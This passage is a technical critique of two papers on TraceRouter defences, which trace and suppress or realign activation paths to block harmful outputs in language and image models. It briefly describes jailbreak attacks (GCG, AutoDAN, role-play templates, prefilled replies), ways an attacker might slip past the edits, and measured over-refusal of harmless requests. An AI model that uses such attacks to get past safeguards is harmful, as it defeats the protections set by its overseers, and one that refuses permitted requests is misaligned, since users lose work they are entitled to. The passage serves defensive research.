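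Marks and colleagues also tested how much of the model's behaviour their circuits explain, by replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value and measuring how much of the model's performance remained. Fewer than 100 features and error components accounted for most of the performance, while circuits made of single coordinates (which they also call "neurons") needed about 1,500 to account for half. The comparison somewhat favours the features, because each error component is a whole vector. In the opposite test, they removed the circuit and kept everything else. Removing a few features was enough to destroy the model's performance, while hundreds of coordinates had to be removed for the same effect.

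The second test is closer to what a defence needs, which is that the model cannot produce harmful text without the path, even if the path could not produce it alone. This evidence suggests that TraceRouter's coordinates are an inefficient unit to intervene on, since it would have to alter many of them to remove a concept that a few features would cover.

In another experiment, which measured the side effects, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier mostly learned to detect gender, and on balanced data it identified the profession correctly in 61.9% of cases. Removing the 55 features that contributed most to detecting gender raised this to 88.5%. Removing the 55 most relevant coordinates raised it only to 75.5%, and the classifier's output still matched the person's gender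 in 73.2% of cases, compared with 54.3% after removing features. Removing equal numbers of each slightly favors features in this comparison, because one feature can span hundreds of coordinates.

These results may not apply to harmful content in a model a hundred times larger. The more recent *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) suggests that features may not be a better unit than neurons, so researchers have not settled the question.

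### Problems with zero ablation

Zeroing a coordinate can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, which can distort Δ. For example, LLaMA3-8B's layers divide each activation by its root mean square, a measure of its overall size, before processing it. The activation (6, 2, 2, 2) has a root mean square of about 3.46, so each 2 becomes 0.58. If the first coordinate is set to zero, the root mean square falls to 1.73 and each 2 becomes 1.15. The layer then receives doubled values for the three coordinates that were not ablated, which can change anything that depends on them. In a vector of 4,096 coordinates the effect is much smaller, unless the ablated ones are unusually large, but Δ still includes it.

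Shi and colleagues accept zero ablation as an approximation to resampling, but neither paper compares the coordinates that the two techniques select. Researchers, including Marks and colleagues, commonly use zero when they have no second prompt to compare with. But TraceRouter already pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless counterpart to find the onset layer. With one more run per pair, the engineer could copy the source coordinates' values from "a friendly man" into the run on "a violent man". That would keep each value within its usual range, and Δ would measure dependence on what distinguishes the harmful prompt from the harmless one.

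### Self-repair

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution and partly made up for the loss.

They used a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport a given athlete plays. They disabled a layer by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts, then measured how much each remaining layer raised or lowered the score of the model's preferred answer. Besides the attention layer that took over, some late layers that normally lower the preferred answer's score lowered it less. Together, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle of the model, where the recovery was greatest.

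Self-repair could cause TraceRouter's trace to miss harmful coordinates. Suppose a late coordinate carries harmful content and would change by 1.0 if nothing compensated for the loss of the sources. If the layers in between restore 70% of the signal, the coordinate changes by only 0.3 and may fall out of the top K.

The other problem is that the formula discards backup routes that activate only after an ablation, which are the routes harmful content could use to get around the defence. For example, a coordinate that is inactive in the normal run and jumps to 3 when the sources are set to zero has a large Δ, so the trace detects it. But f and μ come from the normal run, where the coordinate is never positive, so its FIS is zero. The score could include such coordinates if it also used f and μ from the altered run.

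It is unclear how much this matters in practice. McGrath and colleagues disabled whole layers, a far larger intervention than zeroing a few coordinates, and they studied factual recall. They leave open whether features show the same effect. They also note that compensation is usually incomplete, so ablation still gives some signal. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) studied self-repair further, but neither TraceRouter paper discusses it.

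### Random paths and simpler scores

A flawed score can still select useful coordinates, and the experiments that test the selection are more informative than the formula. Shi and colleagues amplify the path to see whether the model becomes less safe. In two other kinds of test, they replace the path with random coordinates and drop one or two of the three factors in FIS. The table gives the defence success rates from TraceRouter++.

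| Basis for choosing later coordinates | LLaMA3-8B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f × μ × Δ (full score) | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| f × μ | 98.4% | 87.0% | 97.6% |
| f × Δ | 95.6% | 86.8% | 98.3% |
| μ × Δ | 93.2% | 92.4% | 96.3% |
| f only | 98.6% | 63.4% | 97.7% |
| μ only | 98.4% | 86.2% | 97.5% |
| Δ only | 97.2% | 66.8% | 97.6% |
| Random | 62.8% | 51.0% | 84.7% |
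| No defence | 63.2% | 49.0% | 82.2% |

Editing random coordinates has almost no effect, though this control is less strict than it looks. Shi and colleagues apply "identical intervention strength" to them, but realignment moves each coordinate according to the difference between its harmful and harmless distributions. If those two distributions are similar for a typical random coordinate, the same nominal strength produces a much smaller edit. A better-matched control would change the activations by the same total amount for both sets of coordinates.

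The control in the first paper comes closer to this. Shi and colleagues suppressed random coordinates with activations of similar size to those on the path. This control gave a defence success rate of 68.7% on prompts that tend to produce nudity, compared with 82.2% for the undefended Stable Diffusion model and 99.2% for TraceRouter. Suppressing the random coordinates therefore made the model less safe. This is the best evidence in either paper that the method finds something specific, although it covers only one model and one type of content.

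The rows without Δ show how well the method works without the ablation. The ranking in these rows uses only f and μ, so zeroing the sources doesn't affect which later coordinates the method picks. This version still achieves 97% of the full method's improvement over the undefended model on LLaMA3-8B, 90% on Stable Diffusion and 75% on LLaVA. LLaMA3-8B also loses slightly less accuracy on general knowledge questions, scoring 71.4% compared with 71.1% with the full method and 71.5% with no defence.

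Frequency alone does even better on LLaMA3-8B, at 98.6%, and requires only counting how often each later coordinate is positive. The full score does 0.9 points better, which is more than the variation between runs but far less than the 35 points that frequency alone provides. The ablation therefore adds very little to this model's defence, though it may reveal something about how information flows.

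The causal term Δ matters much more for LLaVA than for the other two models. Adding it to f × μ raises the result from 87.0% to 99.4%, but Δ alone reaches only 66.8%, so it is valuable here only in combination. Frequency alone reaches 63.4%, which is closer to the undefended model than to the full score. The full score also does less damage to LLaVA's general abilities, lowering accuracy on a standard test from 47.5% to 47.4%, whereas ranking by f or Δ alone lowers it to 45.1%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the activation statistics and the causal term work best together, which is fair for LLaVA, but they don't discuss why the causal term helps this model so much more.

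Some results are hard to explain. On LLaMA3-8B, f alone gives 98.6% and Δ alone gives 97.2%, but their product gives 95.6%. Multiplying μ by Δ gives only 93.2%, yet multiplying all three factors gives the best result. The standard deviations are below one point, so random variation between runs doesn't explain these differences.

On LLaMA3-8B, frequency alone, which uses the SAE only for the source coordinates, gets 98.6%. In the tests of the SAE, the method reached at most 93.8% with any expansion factor other than 4. By these figures, tracing from a poorly chosen SAE is worse than not tracing the later coordinates.

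### Source coordinates compared with the whole path

The remaining control compares the whole path with the source coordinates alone. The whole path gave better results on all three kinds of model, so Shi and colleagues conclude that harmful meaning relies on "distributed cross-layer circuits".

Suppressing the whole path also edits many more coordinates than suppressing the source alone. In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, it edits ten times as many if the method picks K coordinates at the onset layer and K in each of the nine later blocks. The amount of editing affects the result, since halving K in TraceRouter++ made it 11 points worse on LLaMA3-8B.

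The comparison in TraceRouter++ also varies the type of edit, because Shi and colleagues suppress the isolated coordinates but realign those on the path. In a separate test on the full path, realignment beat a harder form of intervention by 25 points on LLaMA3-8B, so a source-only version that used realignment might have performed considerably better than the one they tested. They report that the source-only version fails most clearly against prefilled answers, where the attacker writes the start of the model's reply, and against P4D, an attack that searches for prompts to get past an image generator's safeguards. These attacks are demanding, but the result doesn't separate the effect of the location from the effect of the edit.

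This result is also in some tension with how the trace works. If suppressing the sources fails, harmful content must be reaching the output without passing through them. But the trace looks for later coordinates that change when the sources are set to zero, so a coordinate that gets its harmful content entirely by another route would score zero. Suppressing the path can help against such content only in coordinates that depend on the sources and also carry what bypassed them. Such coordinates may be common, since each one takes part in many computations, but then suppression would work because of this overlap, not because the trace maps the whole route from source to output.

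Three more experiments could distinguish these explanations. One would alter ten times as many coordinates at the onset layer and none afterwards, to match the size of the edit. Another would spread the original K coordinates across all the layers. A third would start the trace from random source coordinates but still rank the later ones by FIS. If the defence worked just as well from random sources, its effectiveness would not depend on the harmful features found by the SAE.

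## Changing the traced activations: removal, sign reversal and realignment

After tracing a path, an engineer has to decide how to change its coordinates while the model runs. TraceRouter multiplies them all by the same number, while TraceRouter++ replaces each one with a value typical of that coordinate on harmless prompts.

### The suppression rule

TraceRouter splits a layer's activation Z into Z_P, which keeps the path coordinates and has zeros elsewhere, and Z_rest, which keeps all the others. The model then continues from

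Z_new = (1 − λ) Z_P + Z_rest

where λ is the suppression factor. Suppose the activation is (3, 0.5, −2) and the path contains the first and third coordinates, so that the mask is (1, 0, 1). With λ = 1 the new activation is (0, 0.5, 0), and the path is gone. With λ = 2 it is (−3, 0.5, 2).

Shi and colleagues recommend λ = 2. Under their formula, this setting reverses the path instead of removing it, so later layers receive the path coordinates at full size but with the opposite sign. This amounts to subtracting 2Z_P from the activation, which is itself a steering step with a direction that depends on the input. Shi and colleagues nevertheless contrast TraceRouter with activation steering, which pushes an activation in a chosen direction.

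They tested the factor on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts that tend to produce nudity. A higher CLIP score means that images match their prompts better.

| λ | Effect on the path | DSR | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 82.2% | 31.34 |
| 1 | removed | 92.8% | 31.29 |
| 2 | reversed | 99.2% | 31.27 |
| 3 | reversed and doubled | 99.7% | 29.32 |
| 4 | reversed and tripled | 99.8% | 28.87 |
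| 5 | reversed and quadrupled | 99.8% | 28.52 |

Removal alone provides 10.6 of the 17 points that TraceRouter gains over the undefended model. It reaches 92.8%, which is below four older methods in the paper's comparison, including the single-neuron method of He and colleagues (98.5%), so TraceRouter's main result also depends on reversing the sign of the activations.

Reversal might do better than removal because the path doesn't hold all the harmful content. If it did, removing it should be enough. In the earlier toy case, removing the second coordinate from (3, 4) left the harmful meaning *b* with a reading of 1.8, because part of *b* lies in the first coordinate. Reversing the second coordinate instead gives (3, −4) and lowers the reading to −1.4, which more than cancels the harmful content that the selection missed.

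Reversal also does more damage when the input is harmless. In the toy case, it reduces the reading for the harmless meaning *c* from 5 to 1.4, while removal reduces it to 3.2. Yet in the table, raising λ from 1 to 2 lowers the CLIP score by only 0.02 points, so this kind of overlap seems to matter little for ordinary image captions.

The loss occurs between λ = 2 and λ = 3, where the CLIP score drops by almost two points. One possible reason is that λ = 3 doubles the magnitude of each coordinate it reverses, while λ = 2 changes only the sign. Because layers rescale each activation by its overall size, enlarging the coordinates on the path shrinks all the others.

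If the method edits the running total that each layer passes to the next, later edits can undo or compound earlier ones. For example, the first edit changes a coordinate from 3 to −3. If the next layer adds 0.5 and the same coordinate is on the path there too, the second edit changes −2.5 to 2.5, which undoes the first reversal. At λ = 3, each edit would multiply the coordinate by −2, so edits at nine blocks would make it 512 times as large in magnitude. Stable Diffusion's images still match their prompts fairly well at λ = 3, which is evidence against much compounding, at least in that model. Either the same coordinates seldom recur or the method edits something other than the running total.

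Shi and colleagues give no such table for language models or vision-language models, and do not report the values of λ they used there.

### The Taylor argument

The proof in the first paper's appendix is a first-order Taylor expansion, which estimates how a function changes from its slope at the starting point. With harm(Z) for the harmful-output loss and g_harm for its gradient, it reads

harm(Z_new) ≈ harm(Z) − λ (g_harm · Z_P)

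Shi and colleagues write the same formula for a utility loss, which rises as the model gets worse at ordinary tasks:

change in utility loss ≈ −λ (g_util · Z_P)

The argument holds if g_harm · Z_P is clearly positive, g_util · Z_P is close to zero, and the straight-line estimate is still accurate at λ = 2.

The proof only assumes the positive sign, so the experiments are better evidence. When Shi and colleagues amplify the path in Stable Diffusion by a matching factor, the defence success rate drops from 82.2% to 72.2%, so the path seems to push that model towards nudity. In TraceRouter++, however, amplifying the path makes LLaMA3-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B safer, so the assumption cannot hold for every kind of model.

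The straight-line estimate is doubtful because λ = 2 is a large change. Adding the next term of the expansion gives

harm(Z_new) ≈ harm(Z) − λ (g_harm · Z_P) + ½ λ² (Z_P · H Z_P)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how fast the slopes themselves change. Going from λ = 1 to λ = 2 doubles the linear term but quadruples the curvature term. Take a single coordinate z = 3 and suppose that harm equals z², which is 9. The slope is 6, so the linear estimate is that reversal lowers harm by 2 × 6 × 3 = 36. In fact z becomes −3 and harm stays at 9, whereas removal would have brought it to zero. Nobody knows whether real models resemble this example, but the proof has to rule it out.

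Shi and colleagues give three reasons for treating curvature as negligible. The first is that the sparsity of the SAE keeps Z_P small, but Z_P consists of the model's own coordinates, and coordinates with large values tend to get high influence scores. The second is that activation functions such as SwiGLU are piecewise linear. SwiGLU, which LLaMA3-8B uses, is not piecewise linear, because it multiplies a smooth curve by a second quantity computed from the same input. Attention is not piecewise linear either. The third is that harmful features are orthogonal to the rest of the model's computation, but this assumes much of what the argument is meant to establish.

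Shi and colleagues use the same idea to support their claim about utility. They reason that Z_P is nearly orthogonal to Z_rest, so changing one should leave the other's function intact. But the two vectors are exactly orthogonal for any mask, including a random one, because they share no nonzero coordinates. Their orthogonality also doesn't keep their effects separate in later computation. For example, if the activation is (3, 4) and the first coordinate is on the path, the parts are (3, 0) and (0, 4). A unit in the next layer that adds the two coordinates gets 7 before the sign of the path part is reversed and 1 after.

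TraceRouter++ (Shi et al.) concedes this. Its mask guarantees only that unselected coordinates stay the same at the point of intervention. Later layers may mix them with the selected ones, so the paper no longer claims to have proved that utility survives and relies on measurements instead. Its abstract still describes the method as "leaving orthogonal computational routes intact".

### Realignment by quantile mapping

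TraceRouter++ replaces suppression with a method from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes the result as the "least disruptive" transformation that aligns two sets of activations.

For each path coordinate k, the engineer records its values on harmful prompts and on a reference set of harmless ones. The map for a new value v is

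T_k(v) = F_Y⁻¹(F_X(v))

F_X(v) is the share of harmful samples at or below v. F_Y⁻¹ converts that share into the corresponding value among the harmless samples. Suppose the harmful samples are 2, 4, 6 and 8 and the harmless ones are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Three-quarters of the harmful samples are at or below 6, and three-quarters of the harmless samples are at or below 2, so the map sends 6 to 2. It also sends 2 to 0, 4 to 1 and 8 to 3. Reversal would send 6 to −6, far outside the harmless range.

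The formula also caps the realigned coordinate at the highest value among the harmless samples, so a jailbreak that drives the original coordinate to 20 still yields 3. This cap could be useful against an attacker. However, the formula loses resolution, since every value from 6 up to just below 8 becomes 2 unless the implementation interpolates between samples.

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, had already used the same formula, coordinate by coordinate, to steer both language models and image generators. Shi and colleagues call the mechanism in TraceRouter++ novel and do not cite that work. TraceRouter++ adds the restriction to a traced path.

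Rodríguez and colleagues wanted to transport every activation in a model, but storing millions of full quantile maps was impractical, so they fitted a straight line for each coordinate. In the example, the line v/2 − 1 reproduces all four pairs exactly. Most older steering methods only add a constant. The harmful average here is 5 and the harmless average is 1.5, so a constant shift subtracts 3.5 and sends 2 to −1.5, a value that no harmless prompt produced. *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026) also objects that constant shifts ignore how widely the values spread.

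When the aim is to reduce unwanted content, Rodríguez and colleagues also leave values outside the observed harmful range unchanged, because they have too few samples there to estimate the map. A coordinate at 20 therefore stays at 20. This is cautious for ordinary use, but an attacker could avoid the intervention by pushing activations outside that range. TraceRouter++'s formula looks safer against such an attack.

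The order in which the maps are fitted also matters. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted the map for the first layer, reran the model with that map in place, then fitted the next, and found this more effective than fitting all the maps at once. Shi and colleagues describe no such procedure. Suppose a coordinate in layer 5 copies one in layer 4, and an engineer fits both maps on the unmodified model. The layer 4 map lowers a value of 6 to 2. Layer 5 copies the 2, and its map lowers it again, to 0, as it would the lowest harmful value. Across many layers, such repeated corrections could push activations well past the harmless distribution they were meant to match.

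Shi and colleagues also don't specify which tokens supply the samples. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), Rodríguez and colleagues' method averages each coordinate over all tokens in a sample.

The harmless samples come from a pool of prompts that Shi and colleagues wrote or assembled, which does not overlap with their test sets. They found that using more samples improves the defence up to a point, after which adding more gains only 0.1 points. They did not vary the topics of the prompts, which could matter just as much because they determine where the map sends the activations.

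### The effect on harmless inputs

The defended model has no detector for harmful prompts, so it treats every value as if it came from a harmful prompt. In the example, only one of the four harmful samples is at or below 3, so the map sends a harmless 3 to 0. It also sends a harmless 2 to 0. The harmless values 0 and 1 lie below every harmful sample, and an ordinary implementation would send them to the lowest harmless value, so all four harmless values would end up at 0.

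The example is extreme because it uses so few samples, but whenever harmful prompts give a coordinate higher values than harmless ones do, the map pushes harmless activations towards the bottom of their own range. The shift is largest for the coordinates that separate the two kinds of prompt most clearly, which are also where realignment can do most against an attack.

An engineer could leave most harmless inputs unchanged by intervening only on suspicious ones. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) describes conditional steering, which adds a steering vector only when it detects a specified condition. However, an attacker who fooled the detector would bypass the defence.

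### The two propositions

TraceRouter++ offers two propositions in support of realignment. Both depend on the difference between marginal distributions, which describe each coordinate separately, and the joint distribution, which also describes how coordinates vary together.

Suppose harmful prompts produce the pairs (2, 2) and (8, 8), and harmless prompts produce (0, 3) and (3, 0). Mapping each coordinate separately sends 2 to 0 and 8 to 3, which gives (0, 0) and (3, 3). Each coordinate then takes the same values as it does on harmless prompts, so the marginals match, but neither pair occurs on a harmless prompt.

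Proposition 1 gives conditions under which this cannot happen. The separate maps together form an optimal joint map if the path coordinates are statistically independent of one another, on harmful and on harmless prompts alike, and the cost of a move is the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The distributions must also have finite variance, and the separate maps must exist. Shi and colleagues do not claim that real activations are independent, and their tracing method makes independence unlikely because it selects coordinates that respond to the same sources.

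By Proposition 2, an optimal transport map moves activations the least, measured by average squared distance, of all the maps that carry the harmful joint distribution exactly onto the harmless one. This is nearly the definition of optimal transport. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the result applies to the TraceRouter++ algorithm only if its separate maps achieve an exact joint match. The average also covers only harmful inputs, so even an exact match would not limit how far the method moves the activations of harmless inputs, which is what matters for utility.

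Shi and colleagues found that, after the algorithm's mapping, the remaining mismatch is 0.111% for the marginal distributions and 33.05% for the joint distribution. They do not define the baseline for these percentages or name the model. If the baseline is the mismatch before mapping, the method corrects nearly all of the mismatch in individual coordinates but leaves about a third of the joint mismatch. Calling the output a "safe manifold", as they often do, therefore overstates the result. Many realigned activations may be combinations that no harmless prompt produces.

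Joint maps also have problems. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) points out that a transport plan fitted to samples pairs up those samples but gives no rule for a new activation, so it learns an additional function to provide one. A compromise would be a linear map that matches the averages and the covariances (how pairs of coordinates vary together), which *SAKE* (2025) uses to edit facts in language models. This map has a closed formula, so it would take little computation to test on a small path. Other defences steer SAE features or project a whole subspace out of the activation instead of changing single coordinates.

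### Comparing the interventions

To isolate the effect of realignment, Shi and colleagues kept the traced path fixed and changed only the intervention they applied to it. "Linear steering" adds a constant vector. Shi and colleagues do not define "hard intervention", but the work they cite for it suppresses neurons by setting them to zero. The table also includes results for the original TraceRouter from other tests in the same paper. Figures in brackets are accuracy on general benchmarks, and a lower FID is better.

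| Intervention | DSR, LLaMA3-8B | DSR, LLaVA-1.5-7B | DSR, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FID, Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% (71.5%) | 49.0% (47.5%) | 82.2% | – |
| Hard intervention | 74.2% (71.4%) | 77.4% (47.8%) | 96.3% | 19.12 |
| Linear steering | 97.4% (70.5%) | 95.7% (45.6%) | 72.2% | 16.24 |
| TraceRouter | 99.2% (70.7%) | 98.6% (47.2%) | 98.8% | 8.95 |
| Realignment | 99.5% (71.1%) | 99.4% (47.4%) | 99.3% | 8.62 |

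Realignment gives the best defence on all three models, but linear steering achieves more than 90% of the same improvement on LLaMA3-8B and LLaVA. On those two models, most of the benefit comes from shifting the path coordinates in the right direction, and matching the shape of the harmless distribution adds the last few points. Realignment has a clearer advantage in side effects. It lowers LLaVA's accuracy by 0.1 points, compared with 1.9 for linear steering.

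Its failure on Stable Diffusion is strange, because a shift towards the harmless average should not make the model produce more nudity than it does with no defence. Both figures in that row also appear in the first paper with other meanings, 72.2% as the success rate after amplifying the path and 16.24 as the FID of TraceRouter itself. This may be a coincidence, but it could also be an error in compiling the table, so the row is not strong evidence.

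Realignment performs only a little better than TraceRouter. It improves the success rate by 0.3 to 0.8 points, and on LLaMA3-8B the gain is within the variation between runs. It also does slightly better on every measure of side effects, which is modest evidence for the gentler edit. These results don't support the paper's claim that suppression causes "catastrophic" losses of utility.

The results for LLaMA3-8B are also hard to reconcile with one another. TraceRouter suppresses the path and reaches 99.2%, but hard intervention on the path reaches only 74.2%, and suppressing it in the amplification experiment gives 61.4%. Different values of λ might account for some of these differences, but Shi and colleagues do not report the values they used.

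### The strength of realignment

TraceRouter++ has a strength setting too, also called λ:

h_new = (1 − λ) h + λ T(h)

Here λ = 1 means the full map, not removal. In the earlier example, a value of 6 becomes 4 at λ = 0.5, 2 at λ = 1 and −2 at λ = 2, where the edit overshoots the target by the same distance again. Rodríguez and colleagues use the same formula but keep λ between 0 and 1. Shi and colleagues tested a wider range on LLaMA3-8B:

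| λ | DSR, average of five attacks | General knowledge accuracy | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.2% | 71.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 71.5% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 99.5% | 71.1% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 70.3% | 7.6% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 68.5% | 12.4% |

Raising λ above 1 strengthens the defence only slightly and mainly makes the model refuse more harmless requests. The suppression rule on Stable Diffusion, by contrast, worked best when it went past removal. Taking the target from harmless prompts gives the engineer a natural limit on how far to change the activations.

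At half strength (λ = 0.5), the defense is much weaker against some attacks than its average suggests. When the attacker combines a fictional or role-play template with a prefilled answer, the defense succeeds 58.4% of the time, compared with 99.4% at λ = 1.

### Running cost

Shi and colleagues say that TraceRouter adds "negligible additional latency" and report 3.28 seconds per image, but they give no time for the undefended model, so readers cannot check the claim. It is plausible for Stable Diffusion, because the edits are a few multiplications in the text encoder, which processes the prompt before the much longer denoising stage.

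The measurements in TraceRouter++ are more informative, and the cost is not negligible:

| Measure | Undefended | TraceRouter++ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per request | 874 ms | 1,126 ms | +28.8% |
| Output tokens per second | 36.3 | 28.4 | −21.7% |
| Peak GPU memory | 15,357.24 MiB | 15,357.31 MiB | +0.07 MiB |

The model is probably LLaMA3-8B again, and the timings imply answers of about 32 tokens. The program has to reapply the edits for each token.

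The arithmetic cannot explain a delay of this size, because looking up a few values per layer adds little to the billions of operations the model performs for each token. The extra memory is also small, since 0.07 MiB holds only about 37,000 numbers at two bytes each. If the maps used 200 harmful and 200 harmless samples for each coordinate, that would be enough for about 90 coordinates, or roughly three per layer. Either the path is very small, or the program keeps the maps outside the GPU and loses time moving values to and from it.

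In the second case, better engineering could remove much of the delay. Straight-line maps could remove nearly all of it, because they can be merged into the model's existing weights, as Rodríguez and colleagues do, so the model runs at its normal speed. Shi and colleagues did not test whether straight-line maps would defend as well as the full quantile maps.

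## Language models: whether the path carries harmful content or the recognition of it

Shi and colleagues test both versions of their defence on LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B, and both block almost every attack in the main tests. But another experiment in TraceRouter++ suggests that the traced path in a language model helps the model recognise harmful requests and refuse them. If so, the defence cannot work in the way both papers describe, which is by stopping harmful content before it reaches the output.

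### Results against five kinds of attack

The main tests use five kinds of attack. GCG adds a string of characters to the request, which a program finds by using the model's gradients to make a compliant answer more likely. AutoDAN also searches automatically, but it produces readable text. A template attack puts the request inside a ready-made frame, such as a role-play. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, and the fifth attack combines a template with a prefill. Shi and colleagues report these defence success rates in the first paper:

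| Attack | LLaMA3-8B, undefended | LLaMA3-8B, TraceRouter | Mistral-7B, undefended | Mistral-7B, TraceRouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 99% | 4% | 98% |
| AutoDAN | 87% | 100% | 22% | 99% |
| Template | 98% | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Prefill | 41% | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| Template and prefill | 2% | 99% | 4% | 98% |
| Average | 63.2% | 99.6% | 6.6% | 98.8% |

On LLaMA3-8B, TraceRouter's gains across the five attacks add up to 182 points, and the last two attacks, which use a prefill, account for 156 of them (86%). The undefended model already blocks 91% of the other three attacks on average, and TraceRouter raises this to 99.7%.

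A prefill attack requires control over the start of the reply. Anyone who runs an open model has that control, but a company that hosts the model can withhold it from users. For a company that does, only the first three rows are relevant, and the improvement is about 9 points instead of 36.

Mistral-7B gains at least 77 points on every attack, since without a defence it complies with nearly all of them. This makes it better evidence that the method can protect a model with weak safeguards of its own. However, all these results are against fixed attacks. When the attacker optimises GCG against the defended model, even the later TraceRouter++ blocks only 73.4% of attempts on LLaMA3-8B and 52.4% on Mistral-7B.

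### Comparison with other defences

TraceRouter++ compares both versions with five older defences. DeepAug and DeRTa train a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful reply. LEACE erases a concept from the activations with a linear projection. HumorReject trains the model to deflect harmful requests with humour, so that its safety does not depend on opening with a refusal. Circuit breakers retrain the model's internal representations of harmful content. The table gives each method's average success rate over the five attacks, with its over-refusal rate in brackets.

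| Defence | LLaMA3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% (3.2%) | 6.6% (1.2%) |
| DeepAug | 60.2% (39.6%) | 31.2% (62.0%) |
| DeRTa | 83.2% (27.6%) | 62.0% (74.4%) |
| LEACE | 69.0% (3.6%) | 21.2% (3.2%) |
| Circuit breakers | 97.4% (4.4%) | 90.6% (3.6%) |
| HumorReject | 98.8% (5.2%) | 96.6% (6.0%) |
| TraceRouter | 99.2% (3.6%) | 97.8% (2.8%) |
| TraceRouter++ | 99.5% (3.5%) | 98.8% (2.3%) |

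The results for TraceRouter are slightly lower than in the first paper because Shi and colleagues ran it again and averaged five runs.

The differences at the top of the table are small. The older defences' scores on individual attacks are all whole numbers, which is consistent with 100 attempts per attack. If that is the sample size, TraceRouter failed on 2 of 500 attempts against LLaMA3-8B in the first paper, HumorReject on 6 and circuit breakers on 13. The gap between 2 and 6 could easily be chance. On Mistral-7B the failure counts are 6, 17 and 47, which is better evidence of an improvement.

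The over-refusal rates come from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. If the set has 250 prompts, as the percentages suggest, LLaMA3-8B refuses 8 of them undefended, about 9 with TraceRouter++, 11 with circuit breakers and 13 with HumorReject. TraceRouter++ adds very few refusals on this test, while DeepAug and DeRTa make both models refuse a large share of harmless requests.

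Shi and colleagues measure the effect on general knowledge with Global-MMLU-Lite, a multiple-choice test based on the MMLU benchmark. TraceRouter++ lowers LLaMA3-8B's accuracy from 71.5% to 71.1% and Mistral-7B's from 63.0% to 62.4%. For the original TraceRouter, both papers report a loss of 0.8 points on LLaMA3-8B, but the reported loss on Mistral-7B is 0.5 points in the first paper and 1.2 in the second. The new method's 0.6-point loss on Mistral-7B is therefore no smaller than the original's by the first figure, and half as large by the second.

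These losses are small, but neither paper reports the same test for HumorReject or circuit breakers, so it is impossible to say whether those methods cause larger losses. A multiple-choice test is also a poor measure of whether a model can still write well or follow detailed instructions.

### Circuit breakers since 2024

Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024. Their method fine-tunes a model until its activations on harmful content are orthogonal to the original model's, meaning they point in an unrelated direction. This makes it harder for the model to continue a harmful answer, even one it has already begun. The method's aim is close to TraceRouter's, but it changes the weights and needs neither an SAE nor a trace.

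In Shi and colleagues' tests, circuit breakers still do well two years later, with few unnecessary refusals. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), however, used circuit breakers as a baseline on four models and found that they generally did worse than every other defence it tested. Their fluency score fell close to zero on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, but not on Llama-3.1-8B.

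The fluency score covers only answers to harmful requests. A circuit breaker is meant to disrupt those answers, so a low score doesn't show that the model writes badly when answering harmless requests. The paper still counts fluency as one of three equal parts of a model's usefulness, so a loss of fluency alone can lower the usefulness score by up to a third of its full range.

The result still reveals a weakness, because these models apparently responded with nonsense to plain harmful requests that a well-behaved model would refuse in a clear sentence. The researchers followed the original training procedure, whose settings may not suit every model. Circuit breakers therefore seem to remain a strong defence on some models but do not transfer reliably to others.

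### Amplifying and suppressing the path

To check whether the path has the effect they claim, Shi and colleagues strengthened its activations in one set of runs and weakened them in another. The first paper reports this test only for image generators. TraceRouter++ adds a language model and a vision-language model:

| Model | Undefended | Path amplified | Path suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 63.2% | 75.8% | 61.4% |
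| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.0% | 78.6% | 18.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 82.2% | 73.5% | 98.8% |

If the path carries harmful content to the output, amplifying it should make a model less safe and suppressing it should make the model safer. This happens in Stable Diffusion, but the two language models become safer when the path is amplified and less safe when it is suppressed.

The evidence is strongest for LLaVA, which loses 31 points under suppression and gains 30 under amplification. LLaMA3-8B loses only 1.8 points under suppression, not much more than the standard deviation of 1.4, so the safer conclusion is that suppression had little effect on it. That is still a serious problem for the original account, which predicts a large improvement.

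LLaMA3-8B probably also has ways to recognise harmful requests that don't depend on the path, because suppressing the path caused only a small loss. Without a defence, this model blocks 88% of GCG attacks, 87% of AutoDAN attacks and 98% of template attacks, so its average had plenty of room to fall. If recognition depended entirely on the path, suppression should have removed much of this resistance. However, the paper doesn't break the result down by attack, so it doesn't show whether this holds for each one.

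A plausible explanation for the difference between text and images is that Stable Diffusion has no way to refuse. Its text encoder only describes what to draw, so a representation of nudity there mainly makes the picture more likely to contain nudity. In a language model trained to refuse, a representation of bomb-making can supply the subject of an answer, but it can also trigger a refusal.

TraceRouter's selection procedure cannot separate these uses. The feature ranking requires only that a feature be more active on harmful prompts, which is true of a feature that detects harm, and the influence score doesn't depend on the model's output. The papers also don't state whether the harmful prompts used for selection include successful jailbreaks. If these prompts are mostly plain requests that the model refuses, the procedure could select features involved in preparing the refusal.

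### Harmfulness and refusal

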